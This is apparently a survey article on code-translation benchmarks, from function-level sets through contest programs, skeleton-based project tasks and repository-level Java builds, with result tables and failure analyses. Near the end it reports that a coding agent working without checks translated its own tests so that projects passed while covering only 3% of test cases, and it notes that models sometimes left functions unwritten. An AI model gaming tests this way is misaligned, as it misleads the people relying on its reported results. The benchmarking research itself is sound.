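Davis examined the Java part of TransCoder's test set shortly after its release. The examples average about 11 lines, and none defines a class. Functions call themselves or the standard library, but he found none that calls another user-written function. Of the first 100 examples, 45 use only features taught in the first month of a beginners' Java course. He concluded that the scores don't measure how well a model translates the rest of the language, including the parts where Java, C++ and Python differ most.

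Later function-level sets have similar gaps. *TransLibEval* (Xue, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) reports that only 7 of PolyHumanEval's 164 tasks depend on a library, and that scores fall sharply when functions call third-party libraries. RustRepoTrans showed that scores also tend to be lower when a function has to fit into a real project. An isolated function shares no types with other files and doesn't have to follow a project's conventions for names or error handling. It also needs no build file, so a high score doesn't show that a model could write a working `pom.xml`.

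Testing functions in isolation can even penalise code that a real project requires. Yang and colleagues examined 70 of GPT-3.5's failed translations from C++ to Java. In 21 of them, the only mistake was that the model had added `import` lines or wrapped the function in a class. A complete Java file needs a class and often needs imports, but the test script did not allow for them.

The main argument for testing functions in isolation is that failures are easy to interpret. Xue and colleagues chose single functions for their library benchmark to remove most outside influences, such as dependencies on other files. Yang and colleagues could sort 174 of GPT-3.5's failures by cause, after setting aside 21 formatting cases.

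| Cause | Failures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Logic | 67 | The source finds the largest of the first n items, and the translation searches the whole list |
| Syntax | 38 | The translation applies `!` to a number, which C++ allows and Java doesn't |
| Input or output type | 26 | The translation takes a whole number where the function needs text |
| Precision | 20 | The translation into Python uses `/` where it needs whole-number division |
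| Library call | 14 | The translation calls a C++ method that Java doesn't have |
| Other | 9 | |

Type errors were the most common cause of failure in translations from Python to C++, accounting for 37% of failures. Giving the model the target function's declaration should prevent most of them. HumanEval-X and PolyHumanEval both provide it, so they don't test whether a model can work out the types itself, which it would often have to do when translating a Python project.

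Because PolyHumanEval uses the same problems in every language, it can also test reading a language separately from writing it. StarCoderBase's training data contained no Swift. Its 15-billion-parameter version still translated 80.5% of the Swift functions into Python correctly, but only 34.2% of the Python functions into Swift. The model could evidently read an unfamiliar language much better than it could write it. A failed translation of a whole Swift project would be much harder to trace to that weakness, because a missing library, a wrong shared type or a broken build file could also cause the failure.

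## File level: complete programs, mostly from programming contests

At the file level, the model translates a complete program, so the tester can run the result without writing code to call it. Most of these programs are programming contest entries that read some text, compute an answer and print it. Here is `half` as a contest entry in Python, followed by a correct Java version.

```python
n = int(input())
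print(n // 2)
```

```java
import java.util.Scanner;

public class Main {
    public static void main(String[] args) {
        Scanner in = new Scanner(System.in);
        int n = in.nextInt();
        System.out.println(Math.floorDiv(n, 2));
    }
}
```

The tester compiles the translation and sends it `-7` through standard input, the channel that normally carries what a user types. The program passes if it prints `-4`. A test of the function alone checks only the division, but to pass this test the model also has to write an import, a class and a main method, convert the text to a number, and print the answer in the expected format.

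In return, the model can organise the program in any way, because no test calls a particular function. The same tests also work for every target language, whereas HumanEval-X needed its tests rewritten for each one.

Comparing printed text can mark correct translations as wrong, though. Python prints 0.1 + 0.2 as `0.30000000000000004`, while C++ prints `0.3` by default, so a translation that does the same arithmetic would fail unless the tester allows for small differences.

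### Where the programs come from

The largest collection is *CodeNet* (Puri, Kung and colleagues, 2021), with 13.9 million submissions to 4,053 problems on AIZU and AtCoder, two sites that judge programs automatically. The submissions are in 55 languages, but six languages account for 95% of them. The problems are at high-school or early college level. Puri and colleagues warn that the collection doesn't suit anyone who needs code with enterprise APIs or advanced design patterns.

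The websites accepted only 53.6% of the submissions in CodeNet. *CodeTransOcean*, the paper on a rival benchmark, calls CodeNet unsuitable for translation because about half its solutions are wrong, and *ClassEval-T* (2024), which introduces a benchmark of classes, also calls it noisy. Benchmark designers can easily fix this by keeping only the accepted submissions, since CodeNet records the verdict on each one. Only 51% of the problems come with test data, a shortage that is harder to fix.

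*AVATAR* (Ahmad, Tushar and colleagues, 2021) collects Java and Python solutions to 9,515 problems from seven sources, including AtCoder, AIZU and Codeforces. More than half of the problems come from GeeksforGeeks. The dataset excludes solutions longer than 464 tokens and provides tests for only 250 of the 1,906 problems in the test set.

Their results show that the small models of the time struggled to translate complete programs. TransCoder-ST translated 58.1% of functions correctly from Python to Java, but none of its Java programs ran, because it couldn't write the surrounding class properly. PLBART, another small model, learned from AVATAR to translate Java into Python programs that nearly always ran (96.4%) but rarely gave the right answers (6.8%). It scored 68.9% on functions in the same direction. The gap may partly reflect harder problems, since the programs are contest entries and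 the functions are GeeksforGeeks exercises.

*xCodeEval* (Khan, Bari and colleagues, 2023) uses 7,514 problems from Codeforces and provides many more tests, about 50 per problem. Its translation test set has 20,356 programs in 11 languages. A translation fails if it doesn't compile, crashes, uses too much memory, takes too long or gives one wrong answer. A correct translation from C++ into Python could exceed the time limit just because Python is slower. *CodeScope* (2023) includes software that can run code in 14 languages. Its programs also come from Codeforces, but Wang and colleagues count only 30 Python programs in its translation set, so each one changes the Python score by more than three percentage points.

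*CodeTransOcean* (Yan, Tian and colleagues, 2023) draws mainly on Rosetta Code instead of contests. It covers 45 languages, including COBOL, Fortran and Ada, which matter for old business and scientific software. Yan and colleagues scored most translations by similarity to a reference, which works badly here because Rosetta Code's contributors often solve the same task in different ways. They also ran ChatGPT's Python translations of 350 programs and found that 170 worked, although only one matched its reference exactly.

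A smaller part of CodeTransOcean has 408 programs from *Dive into Deep Learning*, an online textbook with versions of its code for PyTorch, TensorFlow, MXNet and Paddle. All four are deep-learning libraries for Python, so the task is to translate between libraries, not languages. Depending on the pair of libraries, 27% to 31% of the test programs are the same in both versions, so a model could get those exactly right by copying its input.

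### Files no longer than functions

The Python programs in these benchmarks average only 99 to 259 tokens, compared with 65 to 196 for function-level tasks. The deep-learning programs are an exception, averaging 875 tokens by Yan and colleagues' count.

File-level tasks barely test how a model handles long inputs. They also don't test cross-file dependencies, where code in one file uses something defined in another, because each program is a single file.

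But even a short program has parts that depend on each other. Yan and colleagues had ChatGPT translate the 350 programs in pieces, such as individual functions, and then joined the results. The number of programs that worked fell from 170 to 80, perhaps because the model no longer had the context to fit each program's variables and structure together. CodeBLEU rose slightly, from 24.5 to 25.3. Files are worth treating as a separate level because a model that translates functions one at a time may still fail to produce a working program.

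Contest programs also lack most of the explanation programmers leave for each other. *Revisiting the Role of Natural Language Code Comments in Code Translation* (2026) reports tests on programs from CodeNet, AVATAR and CodeTransOcean, none of which had original comments. Adding comments written by language models and translating again improved the results considerably, though some of the gain may have come from the extra attempts. Every model did worse on the CodeTransOcean programs. These were slightly longer than the others, but they also came from a different kind of website, so length may not be the reason.

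### *Lost in Translation*

In *Lost in Translation*, Pan, Sankar and colleagues (2023) examined how such translations fail. They had seven models translate 1,700 pieces of code in C, C++, Go, Java and Python, mostly into several of the other languages. Each model made one attempt at each of the resulting 6,197 tasks. The two strongest models were GPT-4 and StarCoder, an open model trained on code.

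| Source of the code | Pieces of code | Tests for each | GPT-4 | StarCoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeNet (programs) | 1,000 | 1 | 82.0% | 37.3% |
| AVATAR (programs) | 499 | About 25 | 61.5% | 13.0% |
| EvalPlus (functions) | 164 | About 16 | 79.3% | 22.0% |
| Commons CLI (project files) | 22 | Never run | 13.6% | 0% |
| Click (project files) | 15 | Never run | 0% | 0% |

In the paper's summary, success rates range from 2.1% for the weakest model to 47.3% for GPT-4. Each rate is an unweighted average of the five rows, so the two projects make up 40% of the score but only 37 of the 6,197 tasks. Counting every task equally, GPT-4 failed 1,558 and translated about 75% correctly.

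GPT-4 also had much less trouble with complete programs than PLBART did. It translated 79.9% of CodeNet's Python programs correctly, about the same as its score on EvalPlus functions. The CodeNet score may be too high, because a single test misses many mistakes. Pan and colleagues found that translations failed more often where there were more tests, as in AVATAR, although AVATAR's problems may also be harder.

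Eight people spent a total of 630 hours sorting GPT-4's failures by cause. They found 1,748 bugs and divided them into 15 categories. The table shows six of these categories.

| Bug | Share of bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking a rule of the target language | 24.3% | The translation has an unused import, which Go forbids |
| Reading the input wrongly | 18.1% | A line has three numbers, but the translation reads only two |
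| Wrong data type | 11.5% | A 64-bit Python number becomes a 32-bit Java number |
| Missing import | 8.6% | The translation uses a library without loading it |
| Wrong output format | 3.9% | The translation prints `H 5` instead of `H5` |
| Wrong operator | 0.6% | Python's `i // 10` becomes `i / 10` in Java |

Many of these bugs come from the contest format. Mistakes in reading the input made up about 60% of the bugs in translations from Go or C++ into Python, but only one occurred among the EvalPlus functions and none in the two projects. A program that misreads its input may otherwise be correct. A file-level score could therefore underestimate how well a model would translate a library, which usually receives its data from other code.

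The mistake in `half` belongs to the rarest category in the table, although weak tests may have missed some cases. The fix is also easy to get wrong. Pan and colleagues suggest dividing in Java and then calling `Math.floor`, but if both numbers are integers, the division drops the fraction before `Math.floor` is applied, so `Math.floor(-7 / 2)` gives -3 instead of -4.

### Files that can't run alone

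Commons CLI (Java) and Click (Python) are open-source libraries for handling command-line options. Pan and colleagues split them into files and classes, removed the comments, and gave the models one piece at a time. GPT-4's 13.6% success rate on Commons CLI amounts to three files out of 22. Those files passed only a Python syntax check, and none of the project's tests ran. They were also very simple: an exception class with one method, an interface with two declarations, and a utility class with two short methods.

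A file in a project usually needs its neighbours. Here is a Python file that imports `half` from another file in the same package.

```python
from .numbers import half

def middle(items):
    return items[half(len(items))]
```

This file stops at the first line when run alone because Python can't find the package. It also reads no input and prints nothing, so a contest-style test couldn't check it. To translate it into Java, a model needs the name of the class that will contain `half` and the type `half` will return. The model also can't rename `middle` or change its inputs without updating every file that calls it.

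Java allows several methods in a class to have the same name if their parameters differ, but in a Python class a later method replaces an earlier one with the same name. When GPT-4 translated Commons CLI from Java to Python, it sometimes gave such methods different names. This is reasonable in a contest program, where the model can update all the calls at once, but in a project the calls in other files would still use the old name.

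The project files were also much longer. Click's largest file has 2,436 lines, while the Python programs in CodeScope average 28. In nine cases, all from Click, GPT-4 wrote that the translation was infeasible or far from simple. The most common problems in the two projects were limits of the model, such as running out of room for the code (29.4% of bugs), missing imports (27.4%) and leaving out parts of the source (15.7%).

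Length, dependencies and more advanced language features all changed together, so the study can't show how much each contributed to the fall in scores. It also doesn't show what current systems can do with these projects, because a coding agent can open the neighbouring files, which the models in this study weren't given.

### Contest programs in 2026

Researchers still use contest programs to test newer models. Zhao, Yang and colleagues tested models on 200 C programs, about 120 of them from CodeNet, in *Fine-Tuning Qwen3-27B for C-to-Rust Code Translation* (2026). Of the 200, 108 read standard input and 92 take input from the command line. The researchers told the models which method each program uses, so a model couldn't fail by guessing wrong.

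The expected output for each test input is what the original C program printed when run on it. A translation passes if it compiles and prints the same output, even where that output is wrong.

Zhao and colleagues tested the models inside SACTOR, which divides a C program into parts, translates them into Rust and then revises the Rust to make it safer and more idiomatic. It allows up to six attempts per program, using compiler and test errors to guide corrections. They ran the whole set five times for each model and averaged the results.

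| Model | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 72.3% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 77.2% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 83.9% |
| GLM-5 | 84.4% |
| Qwen3.5-27B, after extra training by Zhao and colleagues | 87.3% |
| GLM-5.2 | 89.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code | 90.0% |

Each model has 1,000 results from five runs of 200 programs, so the top two differ by a single result. Claude ran in Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, so its score partly reflects that software. These scores are not comparable with those of Pan and colleagues, who allowed only one attempt.

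The table is good evidence that these systems can translate a small, self-contained C program into a Rust program that behaves the same on the tests, if they can run those tests and correct their mistakes. This is useful for anyone translating short scripts or simple command-line tools. The table is much weaker evidence about large programs. Qwen3.5-27B can take in 262,144 tokens at once, about a thousand times the length of the average CodeScope program.

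Improvement on small programs doesn't necessarily carry over to work on software projects. The extra training, which included matching C and Rust solutions to coding puzzles, raised Qwen3.5-27B's success rate by 15 percentage points. But its score on SWE-bench Verified, which tests fixing real problems in existing projects, fell from 72.4% to 70.6%. That benchmark doesn't test translation, so this is only indirect evidence.

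A file-level score also doesn't measure whether the translated code is useful. Pan and colleagues tried C2Rust, a tool that translates C to Rust by fixed rules, on 200 C programs from CodeNet. It translated 95% of them correctly, compared with 61% for GPT-4. But all of C2Rust's translations used Rust's "unsafe" mode, which permits operations that the compiler can't check for memory errors, while only three of GPT-4's did. Despite its higher score, C2Rust could be the worse choice for a team moving to Rust to prevent memory errors.

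## Functions, classes and skeletons inside a project

Developers usually move a project to another language one part at a time, as Ou and colleagues point out, so new code has to fit code that already exists. Several benchmarks between the usual levels of granularity test parts of this work, and they differ mainly in how much of the target project the model receives. They include RustRepoTrans, ClassEval-T and TransLibEval, discussed earlier, as well as TransRepo-Bench, from *Skeleton-Guided-Translation* (Zhang, Wen and colleagues, 2025), and CRUST-Bench, from the paper of the same name (Khatry, Zhang and colleagues, 2025).

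| Benchmark | Target code that the model receives | Code that the model writes |
|---|---|---|
| RustRepoTrans | One function's signature and the finished code it depends on | One function body |
| TransRepo-Bench | A C# outline of the whole project that already compiles | All function bodies |
| CRUST-Bench | Rust types, function signatures and tests | All function bodies |
| ClassEval-T | None | A whole class |
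| TransLibEval | None | A small class with one method that uses a third-party library |

### A function that needs a type from another file

Suppose a team is translating a shop's software from Python to Rust. The next function checks whether a customer can afford a purchase, with all amounts in whole cents.

```python
from .accounts import Account

def can_pay(account: Account, price: int) -> bool:
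    return account.balance >= price
```

The team has already written `Account` in Rust, in another file.

```rust
pub struct Account {
    cents: i64,
}

impl Account {
    pub fn balance_cents(&self) -> i64 {
        self.cents
    }
}
```

A model that sees only the Python function might reasonably write this:

```rust
pub fn can_pay(account: &Account, price: i64) -> bool {
    account.balance >= price
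}
```

This doesn't compile, because the Rust `Account` has no field called `balance`. The Python code doesn't show that the Rust developers renamed the field, made it private and added a method for reading it. The model could also have chosen a different type for `price`, which might break the code that calls `can_pay`.

The signature of `can_pay` specifies the types but doesn't show how to read the balance. If the model also receives the signature of `balance_cents`, it has everything it needs to write the correct body, `account.balance_cents() >= price`. A failure then shows that the model didn't use the information it was given, whereas a failure without the second signature may just be a wrong guess.

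### RustRepoTrans: one function in a finished project

Claude 3.5 Sonnet translated 43.5% of the RustRepoTrans functions correctly at the first attempt, even when given the signature and dependencies, compared with 74.3% on code without dependencies. Ou and colleagues measured the higher score on 300 CodeTransOcean programs, 100 each in C, Java and Python, translated into Rust. As with DeepSeek-R1, the difference of 31 percentage points doesn't measure the effect of dependencies alone.

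DeepSeek-R1 scored almost the same as Claude on the CodeTransOcean programs but eight points higher on RustRepoTrans. Fitting code into a project therefore seems to be partly a separate skill from translating standalone programs. Even after one chance to correct its code using error messages, Claude scored 87.7% on CodeTransOcean and 56.5% on RustRepoTrans, a gap of 31 points.

In the latest version of their paper, Ou and colleagues attribute 67.6% of failures to dependencies. They classified the causes only for translations that didn't compile, but these made up 92.3% of all failures. The most common compiler error, calling a method that the type doesn't have (as in `account.balance()`), occurred 4,079 times in 1,614 translations. In another example, a model called a supplied function as `resort(...)` instead of `Self::resort(...)`. The models were given the relevant declarations, so these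 mistakes are mostly failures to use the context.

Ou and colleagues also tested the models with incomplete or cluttered context. They randomly removed a quarter, half, three quarters or all of the dependencies. DeepSeek-R1's score averaged about 32% across these four conditions, down from 51.5% with all dependencies supplied. When they added irrelevant functions and types that resembled the needed ones, DeepSeek-V3's successes fell by about 14%, but Claude's hardly changed.

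RustRepoTrans doesn't test the translation of type definitions, global variables or function signatures, so a pass doesn't show that a model could have designed `Account`. To select function pairs, Ou and colleagues looked for similar file paths and signatures, had GPT-4o pick the best match, and then checked it by hand. This method favours functions that stayed fairly intact in the move to Rust. A function that the Rust developers had split into three would probably not have qualified.

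Some models may also have been trained on the answers, since the Rust projects are public. Ou and colleagues argue that training data contains the functions separately, not as matched pairs, but a model that has memorized the Rust function can reproduce it without having been trained on the pair.

### TransRepo-Bench: filling in a C# skeleton

A skeleton is an outline of the target project that has types and function signatures but empty or trivial function bodies. In one TransRepo-Bench project, for example, the skeleton's `GetIndex` function returns 0, and the model has to replace this with the formula from the Java original, `x + WIDTH * y`. The benchmark also supplies the C# tests and build files, so the model doesn't write them.

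Zhang and colleagues took 13 small projects (351 to 1,605 lines) from a Java collection that demonstrates common ways of structuring programs. GPT-4o drafted the C# skeletons, but most of the drafts didn't compile. The researchers spent 25 minutes to four and a half hours repairing each one, about 23 hours in total.

The skeleton allows them to give partial credit. Normally, one compiler error anywhere in a C# project prevents every test from running. Zhang and colleagues avoid this by scoring each test separately:

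1. Software records which Java functions the original version of the test runs.
2. It copies the model's translations of those functions into a clean skeleton.
3. It builds the result and runs the test.

When translations are scored test by test, a mistake in a function called `Draw` doesn't affect a test that uses only `GetIndex`. Scored this way, 10 of GPT-4o's 13 translated projects received some credit. When the researchers built the translations as whole projects, 11 of the 13 scored zero.

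The test-by-test score isn't always higher, though. `bytecode`, one of the two projects that built as a whole, passed 81% of its tests that way but only 22% under the test-by-test method. This may be because copying selected functions leaves behind something they need, such as a helper the model added.

DeepSeek-V3 did best of the six models. On average, 71% of a project's tests compiled with the model's code, but only 22% passed. Most errors in the study occurred when the code ran, not when it compiled. A skeleton can prevent many mismatched names and types, but the model still has to write code that behaves correctly.

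Zhang and colleagues also had GPT-4o translate the projects without a skeleton. The share of tests that compiled fell from 58% to 3%, mainly because the tests called functions by names the translations didn't use. Zhang and colleagues conclude that skeletons are essential. The experiment shows that fixed tests need fixed names, but it is weak evidence about GPT-4o's ability to design a C# project, because a good design with different names would also have failed.

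### CRUST-Bench: 100 C projects with Rust interfaces

CRUST-Bench has more projects, averaging 958 lines of C. Four of the researchers wrote the Rust types and function signatures by hand and adapted the C tests, which took about an hour and a half per project. They also completed 20 of the projects to check that the interfaces were workable.

The interfaces steer the model towards safe Rust. In the `btree-map` project, the C code handles a key through a raw pointer, a bare memory address, while the Rust interface uses `Vec<u8>`, a list of bytes that stores its own length. A line-by-line translation of the C wouldn't fit this interface, so the model has to implement the same behaviour with different types.

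To succeed, a translation must follow the interface, compile and pass every test. The model sees the tests in advance. The table shows how many of the 100 projects succeeded in the first experiments, in early 2025.

| Model | First attempt | After three rounds of compiler feedback | After three rounds of compiler and test feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1 | 15 | 28 | 37 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 13 | 23 | 32 |
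| GPT-4o | 7 | 18 | 22 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 3 | 11 | 14 |

Test feedback helped o1 complete more projects, but fewer of its translations compiled (54, versus 69 with compiler feedback alone). Khatry and colleagues suggest that models made bolder changes when given failing tests, and that these changes introduced new compiler errors. They also used SWE-agent, a coding agent, to repair Claude's first attempts. After these repairs, 32 projects were complete, the same number as with the simpler feedback loop.

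The models failed for different reasons. On the first attempt, o1 broke Rust's rules for sharing data between parts of a program in 42 projects, but repair reduced this to 9. Claude 3.7 left code unfinished in 44 projects, and repair didn't help. Khatry and colleagues trace such gaps mainly to limits on how much a model can write at once, although models sometimes just noted that a function could work "similarly" to another instead of writing it. Some projects may fail because the required output is too long rather than because the model has trouble with Rust.

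By April 2026, a better scaffold had made a large difference. *ORBIT* (Farrukh, Palit and colleagues, 2026) tested a system that sorts a project's C functions so that each comes after the functions it calls. A coding agent then translates them one at a time. After each translation, ordinary software checks that the function's body isn't a placeholder and that the project still compiles. Once all the functions are in place, another agent runs the tests and fixes the failures.

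Farrukh and colleagues used 24 of the CRUST-Bench projects, 22 of them longer than 1,000 lines.

| System | Projects that compile | Projects that pass all tests | Average share of unsafe lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| C2Rust (fixed rules) | 15 | 5 | 69.6% |
| CRUST-Bench's feedback loop | 11 | 6 | 0.68% |
| ORBIT with the supplied interfaces | 24 | 22 | 0.06% |

The feedback loop and ORBIT both used Qwen3-Coder-480B, so the rise from 6 projects to 22 comes from the software around the model (the scaffold), including the additional attempts it allows. A CRUST-Bench score is hard to interpret without a description of the scaffold.

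The 22 successes out of 24 aren't directly comparable with o1's 37 out of 100, because Farrukh and colleagues chose larger projects. *Dependency-Guided Repository-Level C-to-Rust Translation with Reinforcement Alignment* (2026) reports that none of the small models it tested, which had at most 33 billion parameters, completed more than 5 of the full set of 100 projects.

### ClassEval-T: a class without a supplied interface

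In ClassEval-T, the model receives a class and a one-line instruction to translate it. The benchmark has 94 classes, each written in Python, Java and C++, for tasks such as student registration and the board game gomoku. The classes average 67 lines and 34 tests, and none is part of a larger project. Of their 386 methods, 65% use data stored in the class, 26% call another method in the class and 19% use a library.

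DeepSeek-V3 was one of the three strongest models in the original study. The table shows its results when it translated each class in one go.

| Direction | Classes that compile | Correct methods | Correct classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| C++ to Python | 100.0% | 66.0% | 45.0% |
| Java to Python | 98.6% | 61.0% | 35.1% |
| Python to Java | 87.6% | 27.4% | 26.6% |
| C++ to Java | 89.4% | 24.2% | 22.3% |
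| Python to C++ | 80.5% | 29.8% | 24.5% |
| Java to C++ | 78.7% | 24.5% | 20.9% |

In translations into Python, many classes had some correct methods and some wrong ones. In translations into Java and C++, method and class scores were nearly the same, so most classes either passed or failed completely.

This may be because the instruction leaves out the interface, meaning the names and types that the tests use. A Java or C++ test file compiles only if all its names and types match the class, so one mismatch can make every test fail. Python looks up names as it runs, so a mismatch affects only the tests that reach it. Wrong parameters and return types made up 30% of DeepSeek-V3's errors when translating from Java to C++, which also fits this explanation. If the explanation is right, many of the classes that failed may have been close to correct.

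*ClassEval-T* also compares translating a whole class at once with translating its methods one by one. Large models did much better with the whole class. When they translated each method without seeing the others, they sometimes defined a method under one name and called it by another. In DeepSeek-V3's translations from Python to Java, calls to nonexistent functions made up 4% of the errors with whole classes and 18% with separate methods. Translating whole classes helped small models less, partly because about a fifth of the C++ classes were too long for them to write in one answer.

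All eight models in the study date from 2023 and 2024, so the scores are a poor guide to what current models can do. The effect of splitting up a class is more likely to last, because a model can't reliably match a name it hasn't been given.

### TransLibEval: finding an equivalent library

Even a complete set of signatures doesn't settle which libraries the translation should use. A Python program that downloads web pages with `requests`, for example, might need OkHttp in Java or libcurl in C++. These libraries have different functions and settings, so changing the import line isn't enough.

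Xue and colleagues built TransLibEval to test this. They wrote four short Python tasks for each of 53 popular libraries and translated them into Java and C++ by hand. The paper also mentions 200 libraries, but that figure appears to be the number of tasks. Each task is a class with one method whose inputs and outputs are simple values such as numbers and text, so the tests can check the result whichever library the translation uses.

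GPT-4o had the highest average score of the seven models. It translated 73% of the tasks correctly from C++ to Python and 70% from Java to Python, but only 29% from Python to C++ and 18% from Python to Java. The same seven models scored above 78% in almost every direction on functions that don't need third-party libraries.

Xue and colleagues examined 4,831 of GPT-4o's errors and found that about 80% involved third-party libraries. The most common type was a call to a library function that didn't do the required job. GPT-4o also carried Python libraries over into other languages, for example by writing `import numpy` in Java.

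Searching the programming site Stack Overflow sometimes helped models find the right library function, but the results depended on the search terms. A search by name for a Java equivalent of the Python web function `handle_request`, for example, returned code for displaying messages on Android phones.

These failures are hard to interpret because the basic instruction doesn't list the available libraries, so a model may choose a suitable one that the test environment lacks. In a real project, the build file would usually show which libraries the team already uses.

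Sometimes a translator has to build part of the replacement. Xue and colleagues give the example of encryption in C++. The standard library doesn't provide it, so a translation may need several other libraries or some new code. But they dropped 12 tasks that they couldn't translate satisfactorily, including some that used spaCy, a Python text-analysis library for which they found no Java or C++ equivalent. TransLibEval therefore mostly tests whether a model can find a replacement, and leaves out some cases where a translator would have to write one.

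### What a fixed skeleton gains and loses

A fixed skeleton lets a benchmark run the same tests on every model's translation. It also makes failures easier to locate, because every model writes the same functions with the same inputs and outputs. A benchmark with a fixed skeleton can also give partial credit, but not all do. CRUST-Bench fixes the interfaces but counts a project as a failure if any test fails.

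The drawback is that the people who write the skeleton do much of the design. One CRUST-Bench project, `LTRE`, has a C function called `nfa_get_size`. The supplied Rust interface turns it into `len`, a method of the type `Nfa`, as a Rust programmer normally would. C programs often need functions that free memory, but Rust usually frees it automatically, so a good Rust design may leave these functions out. A model that fills in the supplied interface doesn't have to make these decisions.

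Some of these decisions may also be bad. Farrukh and colleagues found that the supplied interface for `libm17` includes global variables that any part of the program can change, which Rust treats as unsafe. In that project, 4% of the lines written with CRUST-Bench's feedback loop were unsafe. If a benchmark penalised unsafe code, the model would lose points partly because of the interface it was given.

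The best evidence on whether models still need supplied interfaces comes from a second ORBIT experiment. GPT-5.2-Codex designed the Rust types and signatures, and Qwen3-Coder filled in the bodies. All 24 projects compiled and 22 passed their tests, the same totals as with the supplied interfaces. In TransRepo-Bench, by contrast, people had to repair most of GPT-4o's skeletons before they would compile. *RECODEAGENT* (Ibrahimzada, Kroening and colleagues, 2026) also leaves the skeleton to an agent.

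But the equal totals don't show that the designs were equally good, because the tests can't measure how natural the code is to Rust programmers. GPT-5.2-Codex kept `nfa_get_size` as a separate function, much as it was in C. This works, but Rust programmers would probably find `len` more natural.

The agent also translated the tests to fit its own interfaces, so the two sets of results come from different tests. An agent that translates its own tests can pass by translating very few of them. When Farrukh and colleagues ran a coding agent without ORBIT's checks, its projects compiled and passed their tests but covered only 64% of the functions and 3% of the test cases.

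A fixed skeleton is therefore a good choice for comparing how well models write function bodies. It also suits a team whose own developers will design the new types and signatures. A team that wants an agent to do the design too needs a benchmark that leaves the structure open, such as RepoMod-Bench, where the agent builds the whole repository from scratch.

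## Repository level: whole projects, with build configuration and resource files

At the repository level, a model usually has to get the project to build, and it may also have to decide how the code fits together. It does neither when it fills in a skeleton. The source files, tests, resource files and build configuration also have to work together.

### From a Python project to a Maven project

Here is one file from a small Python project that finds the middle score in a list. It imports `half` from another file and reads the scores from a resource file.

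```python
import json
from pathlib import Path
from .numbers import half

FOLDER = Path(__file__).parent

def middle_score(name="default.json"):
    text = (FOLDER / name).read_text(encoding="utf-8")
    scores = sorted(json.loads(text))
    return scores[half(len(scores))]
```

The project uses only Python's standard library, so it runs without a configuration file. A Java version built with Maven needs one, and Maven expects each kind of file in a particular folder.

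| Python project | Java project | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| `scores/numbers.py` | `src/main/java/Numbers.java` | `half` |
| `scores/report.py` | `src/main/java/Report.java` | The code above |
| `scores/default.json` | `src/main/resources/default.json` | A list of scores |
| `tests/test_scores.py` | `src/test/java/ScoresTest.java` | Tests for both functions |
| None | `pom.xml` | Build configuration |

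Java has no default values for parameters, so `middle_score` becomes two methods called `middleScore`, one with a file name as its input and one without. Java 11 also has no built-in way to read JSON, the format of the scores file, so the new project needs a library such as Gson. `pom.xml` has to declare Gson, the testing library JUnit, the Java version and the text encoding. This is the main part of it:

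```xml
<properties>
  <maven.compiler.source>11</maven.compiler.source>
  <maven.compiler.target>11</maven.compiler.target>
  <project.build.sourceEncoding>UTF-8</project.build.sourceEncoding>
</properties>
<dependencies>
  <dependency>
    <groupId>com.google.code.gson</groupId>
    <artifactId>gson</artifactId>
    <version>2.10.1</version>
  </dependency>
  <dependency>
    <groupId>junit</groupId>
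    <artifactId>junit</artifactId>
    <version>4.13.2</version>
    <scope>test</scope>
  </dependency>
</dependencies>
```

The command `mvn clean test` downloads the libraries, compiles the program, compiles the tests and runs them, stopping if any step fails. Suppose a model's build file lists version 2.10.9 of Gson, which doesn't exist. Maven can't download it, so it compiles nothing and runs no tests, not even those for `half`, which doesn't use Gson. The translation scores zero even if every line of Java is correct.

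Mistakes with resource files usually do less damage. The Python code loads `default.json` from its own folder, but Maven keeps resources in a separate folder, and the Java code has to load the file by name. If the model's code uses the wrong path, the project still compiles, the tests for `half` still pass, and only the tests that read the scores fail.

### The first version of RepoTransBench

Wang and colleagues released the first version of RepoTransBench in December 2024, with 100 projects to translate from Python to Java. They started with the Python repositories in The Stack and its successor, The Stack v2, and kept a project only if it met these conditions:

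- It had more than 50 stars on GitHub, where users give stars to projects they like, and Python was its main language.
- It used no package from a blacklist of those that would be hard to replace in Java. The researchers drew up this list after reviewing 200 repositories. It includes the deep-learning libraries PyTorch and TensorFlow, the data-science library scikit-learn and the plotting library matplotlib. They kept some projects that used NumPy only for basic calculations.
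- It had tests, and it passed all of them.

The researchers then needed Java tests, so they had GPT-4o translate both the code and the tests. Two people independently corrected each project until it compiled or they had spent more than 30 minutes on it, and a third person checked their work. Of the 100 projects, 83 compiled. For the other 17, the researchers concluded after discussion that the tests had not caused the failures.

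This check can miss tests that compile but have the wrong expected output. Some of the projects may therefore be impossible to pass, and the highest achievable score may be below 100%.

Wang and colleagues also based the Java layout partly on GPT-4o's output. They had the model translate 50 repositories and adopted the layout it usually produced, in which each Python class gets its own Java file and functions outside a class go into one Java class per Python file. The table above follows the same rule.

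In the benchmark, the model receives the Python code, the Java tests and a list of the files in the Java project, and it writes the Java code and `pom.xml`. The researchers moved the resource files themselves, so the benchmark tests whether the new code can find them, but not whether a model would move them.

### Success@k and Build@k

Each model translated all 100 projects three times. Success@k is the share of projects that pass all their tests in at least one of k rounds, averaged over every possible choice of k rounds:

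Success@k = [1 / (C(n, k) × N)] × Σ |T_i₁ ∪ T_i₂ ∪ … ∪ T_iₖ|

N is the number of projects (100) and n is the number of rounds (3). T_i is the set of projects that passed every test in round i, and the sum covers all C(n, k) ways to choose k rounds. Build@k uses the same formula but replaces T_i with B_i, the set of projects that built successfully in round i. Success@k equals pass@k if each project counts as one problem.

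Wang and colleagues also report an average pass rate, the share of tests passed, averaged over all projects and rounds. A project that doesn't build passes no tests, so it counts as zero.

The table shows six of the eleven models, before any debugging.

| Model | Released | Build@1 | Success@1 | Success@3 | Average pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 28.33% | 7.33% | 12% | 16.5% |
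| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | June 2024 | 16.84% | 4.86% | 7% | 8.4% |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 9.00% | 4.00% | 8% | 6.4% |
| DeepSeek-V2.5 | September 2024 | 12.00% | 3.00% | 6% | 6.2% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 5.67% | 2.67% | 4% | 4.7% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | June 2023 | 2.33% | 0.67% | 1% | 1.1% |

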